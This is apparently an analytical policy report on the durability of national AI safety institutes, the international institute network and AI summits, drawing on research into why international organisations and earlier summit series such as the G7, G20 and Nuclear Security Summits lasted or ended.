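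| South Korean institute | A state-funded electronics research institute, at founding | AI Basic Act allows the science minister to run such an institute | A minister's decision not to use that power |
| Japanese institute | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, at founding | Government decision; the host has its own law | A government decision to end the programme |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024; tasks in the EU's AI Act | Commission reorganisation, though the tasks would remain |

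The EU has the firmest arrangement, because the AI Act requires the Commission to supervise the makers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission could rename its AI Office or divide the staff, but it would still have to do that work unless EU legislators changed the law.

The South Korean act, which took effect in January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to run an institute. A future minister who wanted to keep the institute going would already have a legal basis for doing so. Parliament passed the act before Yoon Suk Yeol was removed from office in April 2025, so his successor inherited both the law and the institute.

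The Japanese institute is part of a larger organisation that has its own founding law. Closing that organisation would be difficult, but the government could end the AI programme and leave the rest in place. The American institute is in a similar position inside NIST.

### The American institute under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. No statute barred the administration from closing the institute, but that June it gave the institute a new name and mission instead.

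The centre's leadership became much less stable in 2026. ABC News reports that a new director took the job in April and was fired within days. The next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as its acting director.

On 4 June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House proposal that would write existing federal AI programmes, including the centre, into law and override state AI laws for three years. The proposal's sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

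Obernolte also sponsored a bill that dealt only with the centre and so avoided the dispute over state laws. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum the centre could receive in 2026.

Even the bill's supporters thought this was too little. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

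After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and in June Obernolte was talking about getting it ready for the House floor. The bill does not seem to have changed the centre's position by the autumn. In November, ABC News still described the centre as a division of the Commerce Department with $10 million a year, and mentioned no new law.

If the bill becomes law, it should make the centre harder to close, but probably by less than Lewis's figures suggest. Those figures compare agencies that began with a statute to those that did not, and the centre would gain its statute years after its founding. Congress would also still have to fund the centre each year, and it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment even though a statute had established that office.

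The unanimous vote may be a better sign than the law that the centre will survive. In Lewis's account, agencies die when their opponents gain power, and in June the centre had no open opponents on the committee that oversees it. But few politicians had to give anything up to vote for the law, because the committee had postponed the argument about money.

### Who runs the American centre?

The White House was becoming more involved in the centre even before the committee voted. Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported on 12 October that about six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House,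 where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

A White House official told The Information that the reasons for the move were poor coordination with the Commerce Department and the need for the centre's leaders to be closer to where the administration made its decisions on AI. This is plausible, because the centre has a part in the administration's plan for testing advanced models before release. In the same month, Trump made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

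The Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November described only the informal reporting arrangement, citing two former government officials who would not be named. In both accounts, control was moving towards the White House, but it is unclear how many people had formally changed jobs.

Some critics worry that politics could influence judgements about cyber-attacks and biological weapons, or that the White House could soften findings that might embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would handle such work. Others argue that a closer link to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

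Both sides could be right. A president is less likely to close an office he finds useful, so White House control may help the centre survive this administration. But it could also make the centre look like part of Trump's staff, which would give the next president a reason to replace it. Boin and colleagues describe earlier work by Lewis, which found that agencies lasted longer when they stood outside the existing bureaucracy and had leaders with fixed terms, but the centre is moving in the other direction.

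The end of publication is harder to explain. Congress was already asking about it in August, so the October plan to move officials cannot have caused it, although the invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross came earlier. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, saying only that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would maintain American leadership.

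Some results may be worth keeping secret, since a detailed report on a model's ability to attack computer networks might help attackers. But that would not obviously justify withholding every report, and the administration has not publicly made this argument. Unless the reports are published, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has influenced the findings, so the critics' concern is reasonable even though they have not shown any interference.

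The bill would keep the centre inside NIST by law, so an administration could not openly transfer the whole body to the White House. It would do much less to stop officials from taking informal instructions.

### The British institute under Labour

The British institute faced its first change of government before the American one did, when Labour took office in July 2024. No statute established the institute, so Keir Starmer's government could have closed it with little more than an announcement, but kept it and most of its work.

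This fits the finding that a change of party does not matter much in Britain, but it is only one case, and an easy one, because Labour did not object to the institute's purpose. In the United States, the new president had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy.

Andy Burnham's decision in July 2026 to move the British institute to the Cabinet Office resembles the American changes in that both institutes ended the year closer to the head of government. But Burnham moved the whole institute openly, whereas in the American case a few senior officials reportedly moved while the centre formally stayed where it was.

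The British institute has also continued to test new models and publish results in 2026. It has about eight times the American centre's annual budget, according to ABC News, although most leading AI companies are American.

However, the institute's legal position is no stronger than the American centre's. Burnham moved it easily, and a later prime minister could move it again, merge it or close it. James and colleagues' results suggest that the danger may come from an ambitious new minister, even one from the same party. Being in the Cabinet Office gives the institute a powerful patron for as long as the prime minister is interested in AI.

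## What happens when a great power loses interest or leaves?

Most international organisations survive when a member leaves, even a powerful one. They are in more danger when power shifts quickly among the leading states, and perhaps when a founding member leaves. The United States has not left the AI summit series or the institute network, but it no longer leads either. In autumn 2026 it turned to a voluntary accord with its own AI companies and a dialogue with China.

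### Do wars and power shifts kill organisations?

Formal organisations were far more likely to end in the 1940s than in the 1980s. The rate rose again in the 1990s, when 18% of them ended. The peaks coincide with the Second World War and the end of the Cold War, which suggests that organisations end when the political order around them collapses.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, tested this idea by using an index of population, industry and military strength to identify when the relative power of the major states changed fastest. She added the Great Depression and the years of African decolonisation, which the index would have missed. The table gives her results for four turbulent periods and two calm ones.

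| Period | All organisations that ended, per decade | Technical | Non-technical | Under ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35% | 11% | 46% | 35% |
| 1929–1938 | 22% | 29% | 24% | 26% |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 16% | 38% | 55% |
| 1968–1978 (calm) | 8% | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| 1979–1988 (calm) | 6% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 9% | 18% | 10% |

Technical organisations survived better than others in all of these periods except the Depression, when they may have run out of money. A large membership also helped. Between 1939 and 1949, 40% of organisations with fewer than ten members ended, compared with 15% of those with more than twenty. Her claim that upheaval is especially dangerous for young organisations is less secure, because it depends heavily on the 1940s. In the 1990s, young organisations ended less often than average.

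The European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the river open to shipping, shows how a power shift can end an organisation. Nazi Germany stopped cooperating with it in 1936 and declared it dissolved in 1940. After the war, Britain, France and the United States wanted to restore free navigation under a revised commission. But the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the countries along the river, and it led a new agreement without the three western powers. A similar commission for the Rhine survived because the western allies controlled that river.

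Debre and Dijkstra found nearly the opposite. In their sample of 150 organisations, war between members, changes in the distribution of power and disagreement among members had no significant effect on whether an organisation died.

Both results can be true, partly because the two studies measure different things. Debre and Dijkstra's war variable records whether any two members of an organisation fought each other in a given year. It would not count the end of the Cold War, although that ended the Warsaw Pact. Six of their seven models also measure disagreement by votes in the UN General Assembly, so they leave out the years before 1945, including the First World War and nearly all of the Second.

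The results also depend on what counts as failure. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts replacements and mergers as endings, while Debre and Dijkstra's models of death cover only the 36 organisations that ended without either. When Debre and Dijkstra studied replacement separately, disagreement among members did matter. In their main model for the years since 1945, a one-point increase in the spread of members' voting positions was associated with about six times the risk of replacement. There were only 16 replacements, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it makes sense that governments deadlocked in one forum would try to start another.

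With so few deaths, Debre and Dijkstra could also have missed a real effect. The same model estimates the risk of death in a year of war at 95% of the usual risk, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the usual risk to more than two and a half times it.

Debre and Dijkstra argue that shocks kill small organisations, while those with large secretariats usually cope. Their explanation fits the fact that few large organisations have died, but none of their main models tests whether shocks affect small and large organisations differently.

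A third study supports Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, at least for the First World War. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) counted only deaths without a successor, as Debre and Dijkstra did, but used a much larger dataset. An organization's risk of death was about nine times as high during the First World War as in other years. It was about twice as high during the Second, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

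If Debre and Dijkstra are right about size, the AI summit series and the institute network are both vulnerable, since neither has its own staff. The summits at least attract many countries. The network has only ten members, though its technical work counts in its favour.

### What happens after a member leaves?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mainly studied whether withdrawals cause organisations to die. Their data cover 532 formal organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They tested whether the risk of death rose in the year after a government announced its withdrawal. They used the year of the announcement because the other members could react from then on.

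On average, an international organization's risk of dying did not rise significantly after withdrawals, whether one member left or several did. Only 7% of the organizations that died had a member withdraw first, and about 40% of the states that left later came back. A government usually leaves because it disagrees with the other members, who may find it easier to work together once it has gone.

The result for group departures is not very firm. An earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that an organization's risk of death did increase when a larger share of members left.

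The departure of a founding member was more dangerous, with a risk of death about five times as high (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 20). The departure may often be a symptom of existing trouble, though. In 1982, for example, the United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign the agreement that replaced its expiring treaty, and the council died in 1990. But new technology had already reduced demand for tin, and the council could not keep prices up, so it would have been in trouble even if both had stayed.

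Exits by economically powerful states had the opposite effect. A state counted as powerful if its economy was among the organisation's three largest or in the top fifth of its members. The published coefficient for such an exit is −37, which would reduce the risk of death almost to zero. An estimate that extreme usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful state announced its exit. But five of the 51 organisations that experienced such an exit did eventually die. The twelve that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 all survived, and it later rejoined six of them.

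What happened next depended on whether the remaining members reformed the organisation and whether the powerful state returned.

| | The state returned | The state stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| **Members reformed the organisation** | United States and UNESCO, 1983–2003 | United States and the UN Industrial Development Organization, from 1995 |
| **No reform** | South Africa and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, 1963–1993 | Australia and the International Bauxite Association, from 1991 |

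The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left. The organization cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The bauxite association did not recover after Australia left. Australia mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore that aluminium comes from, and the other producers could do little to manage the market without it.

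AI is uncomfortably similar to bauxite in this respect. If the United States withdrew, other governments could replace its money fairly easily, but most of the leading AI companies would still be American.

A return may also be temporary. Shortly before Joe Biden took office, Debre and Dijkstra wrote in *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions* that the damage from Trump's first term was largely reparable. Biden took the United States back into UNESCO, but Trump later withdrew it again.

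### Which bodies cope without the United States?

Heinkelmann-Wild's working paper *After Exit* (2021) examined 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an international organisation or agreement, including cases in which it formally remained but stopped all its funding, or signed an agreement but never ratified it. He called an institution resilient if participation, commitment and activity all held steady or increased, generally over the following ten years. About 65% of the institutions met this test, which is stricter than survival. The share was 80% for organisations and 55% for agreements.

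He found four factors that help to explain the difference. A simple version of his model is:

log-odds of resilience = −0.95 + 0.11*P* + 1.91*I* + 1.72*H* − 1.91*R*

*P* is the number of other powerful states taking part. *I* measures institutionalisation and increases with precise rules, a large independent secretariat and powers to monitor or enforce. *H* is 1 if the institution deals with human rights, and *R* is 1 if the problem is hard to solve without the United States or if Washington actively undermines the institution from outside.

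The model gives a rough estimate of how an American exit could affect the AI summits. The probability of resilience would be about 74% if the United States were not essential to the subject and 29% if it were, assuming that the other 18 countries in the G20 continued to attend and that the summits scored zero for institutionalisation and human rights. The model was not designed for summits, so neither figure is a forecast. But the gap between them shows how much depends on whether other governments can do useful work on AI without the country where most of the leading companies are based.

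In a later book manuscript with the same title, Heinkelmann-Wild credits resilience mostly to other Western governments and to secretariats that take over leadership. The summits have no secretariat, so other governments would have to provide nearly all of that leadership. In *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test* (2025), an interview with his university, LMU, he said that European governments were doing less to defend international institutions than in Trump's first term. He attributed this to right-wing populism, the effects of the pandemic and fear of losing American protection against Russia.

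Institutions can prepare for a great power's exit by relying less on its money. UNESCO once got more than 20% of its budget from the United States, but had reduced this to about 8% by the time Washington rejoined under Biden, which made the next exit much less painful. *The West Must Act Decisively* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) recommends that governments accommodate American demands where possible and defend institutions where necessary. The institute network's decision to drop "safety" from its name looks like such an accommodation, whether or not the members intended it as one.

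### How far has the United States pulled back?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the declaration, and Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain, which had started the summits, did not sign either. A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, but Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said the administration rejected global governance of AI.

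In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Neither the AI summits nor the institute network was on the list.

The United States could not formally leave the summits, because the summits have no membership. A government that loses interest can send a junior official, refuse to sign the declaration or stay away. The studies of withdrawal would not record any of this, so they provide little evidence about the most likely way for the summits to lose American support.

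The United States is still a member of the institute network. It was the network's first chair, but Britain now coordinates the work. The administration seems to object much less to comparing methods of testing AI than to negotiating political declarations about it. If the United States did leave, the findings on withdrawal would support opposite predictions about whether the network would survive, because the country is both a founder and the most powerful member.

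### What does China want from the forums?

China has been part of the summit series from the start. It endorsed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris, though the United States did not endorse the one at Paris. But China does not belong to the institute network, and it has promoted its own arrangements. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

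This proposal threatens the summits more by creating a competitor than by prompting China to leave. An organisation with a permanent headquarters could continue its work between meetings, which the summits cannot. It might appeal especially to governments that feel they have little influence over the current forums. Debre and Dijkstra's finding on replacement suggests that governments with very different aims are more likely to try a new body.

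The International Copyright Organization shows the danger of such competition. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calls its end in 1971 an "unlikely death" because it had 14 members on four continents, did fairly technical work and operated in a calm period. But it belonged to a copyright system that competed with an older one for members, and developing countries thought neither system gave them cheap enough access to books and scientific knowledge.

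### The accord and the dialogue

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while China called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The names differ even though Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". In both texts, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which doesn't commit either government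 to much.

A few days later, Trump and the heads of six leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). By the start of October, Trump was also rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

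The accord has since become more concrete. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The talks with China have produced fewer results that outsiders can check. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

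### Do these arrangements replace the wider forums?

The best argument that AI summits weaken when a great power loses interest concerns the companies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen AI companies from several countries made voluntary safety commitments, which were among the most practical results of the summit series. The leading American companies now have an agreement with the US government that includes deadlines and outside auditors. If the US government can get commitments from its companies this way and discuss the most serious dangers directly with the Chinese government, it has less reason to send senior people to a large summit. Other governments might then lose interest too, because the people they most wanted to meet would be absent.

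The AI summits invited China from the beginning, so better relations between the United States and China should make the summits' work easier. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization and the Asian and Pacific Council both dissolved in the 1970s, after the two countries began to repair their relations, but those bodies became redundant because they existed to contain communism in Asia.

The new arrangements may create work for the wider forums, mainly for practical reasons. An incident channel is of little use unless both sides know which incidents to report and how to judge their severity, and auditors need reliable tests. The institute network already works on measurement, and its members could supply some of these methods, even to governments outside the network. The accord also covers only six companies, and the dialogue only two countries. Everyone else still has to deal with the effects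 of AI and may want a forum to influence the companies and governments that build it.

The International Bureau of Education, a small technical body founded in the 1920s, gained work in this way. When governments created the much larger UNESCO in 1945, the bureau's experience made it useful, and it helped develop UNESCO's education programmes. It joined UNESCO in 1969 but kept much of its independence. Taking on work for a larger body can therefore preserve a small body's expertise, even if the larger one eventually absorbs it.

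If a great power loses interest or leaves, the institutes and their network seem more likely than the summits to find new work, because testing methods are useful to any government or auditor, whichever forum sets the rules. The summits seem more likely to be replaced. They are valuable mainly because powerful people attend, and the White House can now give companies and Beijing more direct access to some of those people.

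The dialogue with China is so far a doubtful replacement for anything, because either side can end it. The accord is more substantial, but it is voluntary and closely tied to Trump. The standards due in January 2027 will be an early test of whether the accord competes with the institutes' work or builds on it. If the standards require auditors to use methods the institutes developed together, the network will have gained an important new user. If the companies and the White House write their own methods, the network could go on refining tests that the most important developers don't need to use.

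## What became of earlier summit series started by one leader or government?

Two of the five summit series compared here, the G7 and the G20 leaders' meetings, have continued long after the presidents who hosted their first meetings left office. The Nuclear Security Summits ended on purpose after four meetings, the Global Conferences on Cyberspace lapsed after five, and the Summit for Democracy does not seem to have met since its third summit. None of the five had a permanent secretariat, so the lack of one cannot explain why some lasted and others did not.

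| Series | Founder | Meetings | Hosts after the first meeting | Work between or after meetings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits | Barack Obama | Four: 2010, 2012, 2014, 2016 | South Korea, the Netherlands, the US again | Action plans for five bodies; a contact group | Ended as planned |
| Global Conferences on Cyberspace | William Hague, British foreign secretary | Five: 2011, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2017 | Hungary, South Korea, the Netherlands, India | Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, from 2015 | Lapsed |
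| Summit for Democracy | Joe Biden | Three: 2021, 2023, 2024 | The US with four co-hosts, then South Korea | 16 "cohorts" on particular subjects | No sign of a fourth |
| G7 | Valéry Giscard d'Estaing | About fifty since 1975 | Members in turn | Ministers and leaders' aides | Still meets |
| G20 leaders' meetings | George W. Bush | Twenty regular summits, 2008–2025 | Members in turn | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Still meets |

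### The nuclear summits ended by design

In Prague in April 2009, Obama announced an international effort to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington a year later. The last one, also in Washington, drew 52 countries and four international organisations, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last nuclear security summit*. Its results included "gift baskets", political commitments that groups of participants signed together, which allowed willing governments to go further than the whole meeting would.

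The leaders ended the Nuclear Security Summit series themselves. In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), they declared the end of the process "in this format" and adopted voluntary action plans for five existing bodies: the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), INTERPOL, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and a partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Each government agreed to support the plans only in the bodies it already belonged to.

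A group of governments also promised to keep the work going. World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series* shows that China was one of them. Their joint statement, held in govinfo, the US government's document archive, set up a contact group of senior officials. The officials were to meet every year alongside the IAEA's general conference, check whether governments were keeping their promises, and stay in touch with industry and outside experts. They could also advise their leaders on convening further meetings. The arrangement took little extra effort, because many of the officials would be at the conference anyway and nobody had to volunteer as host.

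It also meant that when Donald Trump became president in January 2017, he had no summit series to abandon. But the work lost some of its political weight. Reif and Horner (2016), in *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*, reported fears that momentum would fade without the summits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) credited the series with significant progress in securing nuclear materials but found "troubling gaps" in the global system. A contact group can remind governments of old promises, but it gives presidents less reason than a summit does to announce new ones.

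The five bodies that inherited the work also differed in their capacity to continue it. The IAEA has a permanent staff, while the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism has only what Vabulas and Snidal call a "virtual" secretariat, which can organise meetings but do little else.

A fifth summit might have been difficult even under a supportive president. Russia attended in 2014 but refused to come in 2016. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Russia said the process lacked democratic accountability and complained about small groups of states that had the hosts' support.

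### The cyberspace conferences faded, but their offshoot grew

The Global Conferences on Cyberspace are probably the closest parallel to the AI summits. A British government started each series, and both met in Seoul and later in New Delhi.

Hague proposed the first conference in 2011 to discuss "rules of the road" for cyberspace. At the UN, Russia and China were promoting a rival code of conduct that put more emphasis on national sovereignty, according to *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, an assessment from the Indian defence institute IDSA. The disagreement continued at the 2012 conference in Budapest, where European governments stressed human rights and the Chinese representative asked whether the conference was about human rights or cybersecurity.

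The Dutch government worked hardest to make the series last. It spent two years preparing the 2015 conference in The Hague, budgeted €15 million, put four ministries in charge and supported 13 preparatory events around the world. Ministers or their equivalents came from 21 countries. The Seoul conference two years earlier had attracted as many as 43 participants at that level, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. Russia and China sent hardly any officials to The Hague apart from diplomats already in the region.

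Then Mexico, which was due to host next, said it could not. India took over as host, and in January 2017 IDSA wrote that this had revived a "moribund" process. IDSA recommended finding future hosts well in advance.

The fifth Global Conference on CyberSpace took place in New Delhi on 23 and 24 November 2017, according to GFCE's *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017*. The Indian government had wanted a declaration on behalf of all the participants, but Global Partners Digital (2017) reports that it settled for a less contentious statement by the chair. The organisers of a follow-up discussion observed that the momentum behind such events often fades afterwards (IGF, *Unpacking the Global Conference on CyberSpace 2017*), and there was no sixth conference.

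No government seems to have declared the series over. Under the ten-year rule for informal organisations, it would count as alive until November 2027.

The series did leave a lasting organisation. At the 2015 conference, the Dutch launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which coordinates efforts to help countries improve their cyber security. It began with 42 members: 29 countries, seven companies and six intergovernmental organisations. IDSA says the forum was originally going to be attached to Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which Britain had funded after the Budapest conference, but the Dutch decided to lead and host it themselves. The centre was also still active in 2025, when it helped celebrate the forum's tenth anniversary.

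Unlike the conferences, the forum has a secretariat, which Dialogic's *Evaluatie van het Global Forum on Cyber Expertise* describes as the linchpin of the network. GFCE now has more than 260 members and partners, and it held its second global conference in Geneva in May 2025. But it relies on a small group of donors, and its *Implementation Plan Executive Summary* (2025) proposes yearly contributions from members and partners to reduce that dependence. The United States, a founding member, is also leaving, according to HSToday's *White House to Withdraw From Global Forum on Cyber Expertise*.

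The UN now has a permanent forum for Hague's original subject, how states should behave in cyberspace. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* describes a "Global Mechanism" that began work in 2026, with a plenary every year, a review every five years and a UN office as its secretariat. UN expert groups were already working on the subject while the conferences were still running, so it would be too generous to credit the London conference with creating the mechanism. But the mechanism shows that governments had not lost interest in the problem when they stopped holding the conferences.

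### The Summit for Democracy ran out of hosts

Biden promised a Summit for Democracy during his 2020 election campaign. For *Reviewing the Summit for Democracy from a Participating Country Perspective*, Paus (2023) interviewed officials from six countries and the EU about what followed. Leaders of 98 countries took part in the first summit, held online in December 2021, and made more than 750 commitments.

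The United States co-hosted the second summit, in March 2023, with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia. Each co-host could shape its own regional meeting, but the United States still decided which countries could attend. European officials particularly objected to the exclusion of Hungary, which prevented the EU from taking a common position. They pointed out that Pakistan, Serbia and other governments with similarly criticised records had been invited. Some also said the summit's purpose was unclear at first. Of the 90 participating countries, 74 endorsed the declaration, 13 of them with reservations about parts of it.

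At the second summit, the American and South Korean presidents announced that South Korea would host the third, in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon on the Third Summit* (2023). Pacheco Pardo explains that Yoon Suk Yeol's government volunteered because it wanted to make South Korea a "Global Pivotal State", and because hosting such a large and prestigious meeting would help its standing with the G7, a club of democracies.

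South Korea has hosted an early meeting of every series in the table except the G7, as well as the second AI summit. Its willingness to host is therefore weak evidence that a new series has become established. The governments that volunteer after the keenest hosts have had their turn are better evidence.

A month before the Summit for Democracy met in Seoul, experts and officials gathered at Wilton Park, a British venue for policy discussions, to consider what should follow the Seoul meeting. Wilton Park's *Summit for Democracy* (2024) reports clear support for continuing in some form, but says the process would need reliable funding and probably a secretariat to manage the handover from one host to the next. An annex compares six international bodies that work on democracy, and the summit is the only one without a secretariat. Participants also discussed letting an existing organisation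 take over, such as the Community of Democracies, which dates from 2000.

No government appears to have hosted a fourth summit or offered to. Biden and Yoon had both left office by April 2025. The Trump administration ended most American funding for democracy abroad that year. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) found no obvious replacement for the United States as the leading convener of democracies. Governments had started several smaller regional groupings, but these were only beginning to become established.

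The summit's lasting effects are hard to measure because governments already planned to do much of what they committed to. Most of the officials Paus interviewed thought the summit had sped up that work. Spain reportedly developed a fund for women's participation in politics through the process.

Officials also valued the 16 Democracy Cohorts, groups of governments, companies and civil society organizations that each worked on one subject between summits. One official credited the summit with helping to revive the Media Freedom Coalition, a separate group of governments. A cohort on access to justice at first duplicated another coalition's work but later aligned itself with that coalition. In both cases, a coalition outside the summits could continue the work if the summits stopped.

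### Why the G7 and G20 kept going

The French president Giscard d'Estaing hosted five other leaders at Rambouillet in November 1975, and they expected to meet only once. Vabulas and Snidal, drawing on research by Orfeo Fioretos, attribute the G7's survival to positive feedback, in which the first summit's success encouraged governments to meet again and later summits reinforced their commitment.

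Giscard lost the French presidency to a political opponent, François Mitterrand, in May 1981. By then the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Italy had each hosted a summit, and Canada was about to. Mitterrand hosted the one after Canada's, at Versailles in 1982. If he had dropped the G7, France would have refused its turn to host after all its main partners had taken theirs.

The group's focus has also changed since it began with the economic troubles of the 1970s. When the leaders met at Evian in June 2026, they tried to put the war in Ukraine back at the top of the agenda, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signals swift return of sanctions on Russian oil* (2026).

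The G20 leaders' meetings lost their founder much sooner. Bush invited the leaders to Washington in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and left office about two months later. Gordon Brown hosted the second summit in London the following April. Obama, a Democrat who succeeded the Republican Bush, hosted the third in Pittsburgh in September. There, the leaders made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation and planned to meet every year from 2011.

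The G20 leaders' summits built on a forum that already worked. Finance ministers and central bank governors had met as the G20 since 1999, so the members were known and their officials were used to dealing with each other. The G20 could also get work done without its own staff, because its members could steer formal organisations such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

That arrangement is now under strain. The United States boycotted South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025, then took over the chair and dropped almost all of South Africa's development agenda (*Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?*, Institute for Security Studies, published by allAfrica, 2026). It has left South Africa off the guest list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 and added Poland (*US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites*, The Rio Times, 2026). *Why the Trump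 administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (Imray, 2026) traces the exclusion to a diplomatic falling-out between the two countries since Trump's return to office. The heads of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN have not been invited either (*IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026).

Most G20 members opposed excluding South Africa, partly because they feared it would damage the group's legitimacy (Kostina, 2026, *Прошли демаршем*, in the Russian newspaper Izvestia). But the summit is going ahead, and Britain is due to take the chair in 2027. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* argues that a leaner G20 is not inherently a bad idea, but lists Chinese objections and the dispute with South Africa among the barriers to results this year. The series is in no obvious danger of ending, though it may be achieving less.

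### What separates the series that lasted?

Five hand-picked cases cannot establish what makes a summit series last. The G7 and G20 are obvious examples of success partly because they still exist, and they are closely related, since all seven G7 countries belong to the G20. They also share several features that might explain their survival, and these cases don't show which ones mattered. Four differences among the cases seem plausible enough as explanations to check against other series, though each has at least one case that fits it poorly.

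The clearest difference is that the G7 and G20 have fixed members who take turns as host, so nobody needs to find a volunteer. The cyberspace series nearly stopped when Mexico withdrew as host, and the Summit for Democracy apparently stopped after South Korea hosted it. The AI summits also rely on volunteers. The G20 now fits this pattern badly, because one host has excluded a member and invited another country, but its meetings have continued. Perhaps taking turns as host matters more than the exact membership, though one bad year may be too short a test.

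Small membership might matter more to a summit series' survival than fixed membership. The informal organisations in Vabulas and Snidal's data have 24 members on average, and 81% have forty or fewer. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that bodies without a bureaucracy are less effective at coordinating large numbers of states. The last nuclear summit included 52 countries, and the Summit for Democracy invited 120 to its second meeting. However, these figures do not show that larger informal bodies end sooner.

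A recurring need could also keep a series going, although governments can cooperate on a lasting problem without holding summits. Leaders always have something new to discuss about the world economy, while Obama had set a target with a deadline. But the danger of nuclear terrorism did not end when the nuclear summits did in 2016, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative said it was continuing to evolve. The leaders stopped meeting because they had decided to leave the work to other bodies.

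The third difference is the work ministries do between summits. Finance ministries and central banks have to deal with each other whether or not their leaders meet, and their officials usually stay when a president leaves. A new leader therefore has officials who already know how the forum works and can prepare the next meeting. A host that builds a team for one conference, as the Dutch did in 2015, leaves the next host no such group.

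The Summit for Democracy is a difficult case because its cohorts often involved several ministries in each participating government. Officials told Paus that they wanted to continue the work, either in the existing format or through other forums, but they were committed to the subject and could pursue it without another summit. Ministries may help a series survive only when they need the leaders' meeting to settle things they cannot settle themselves.

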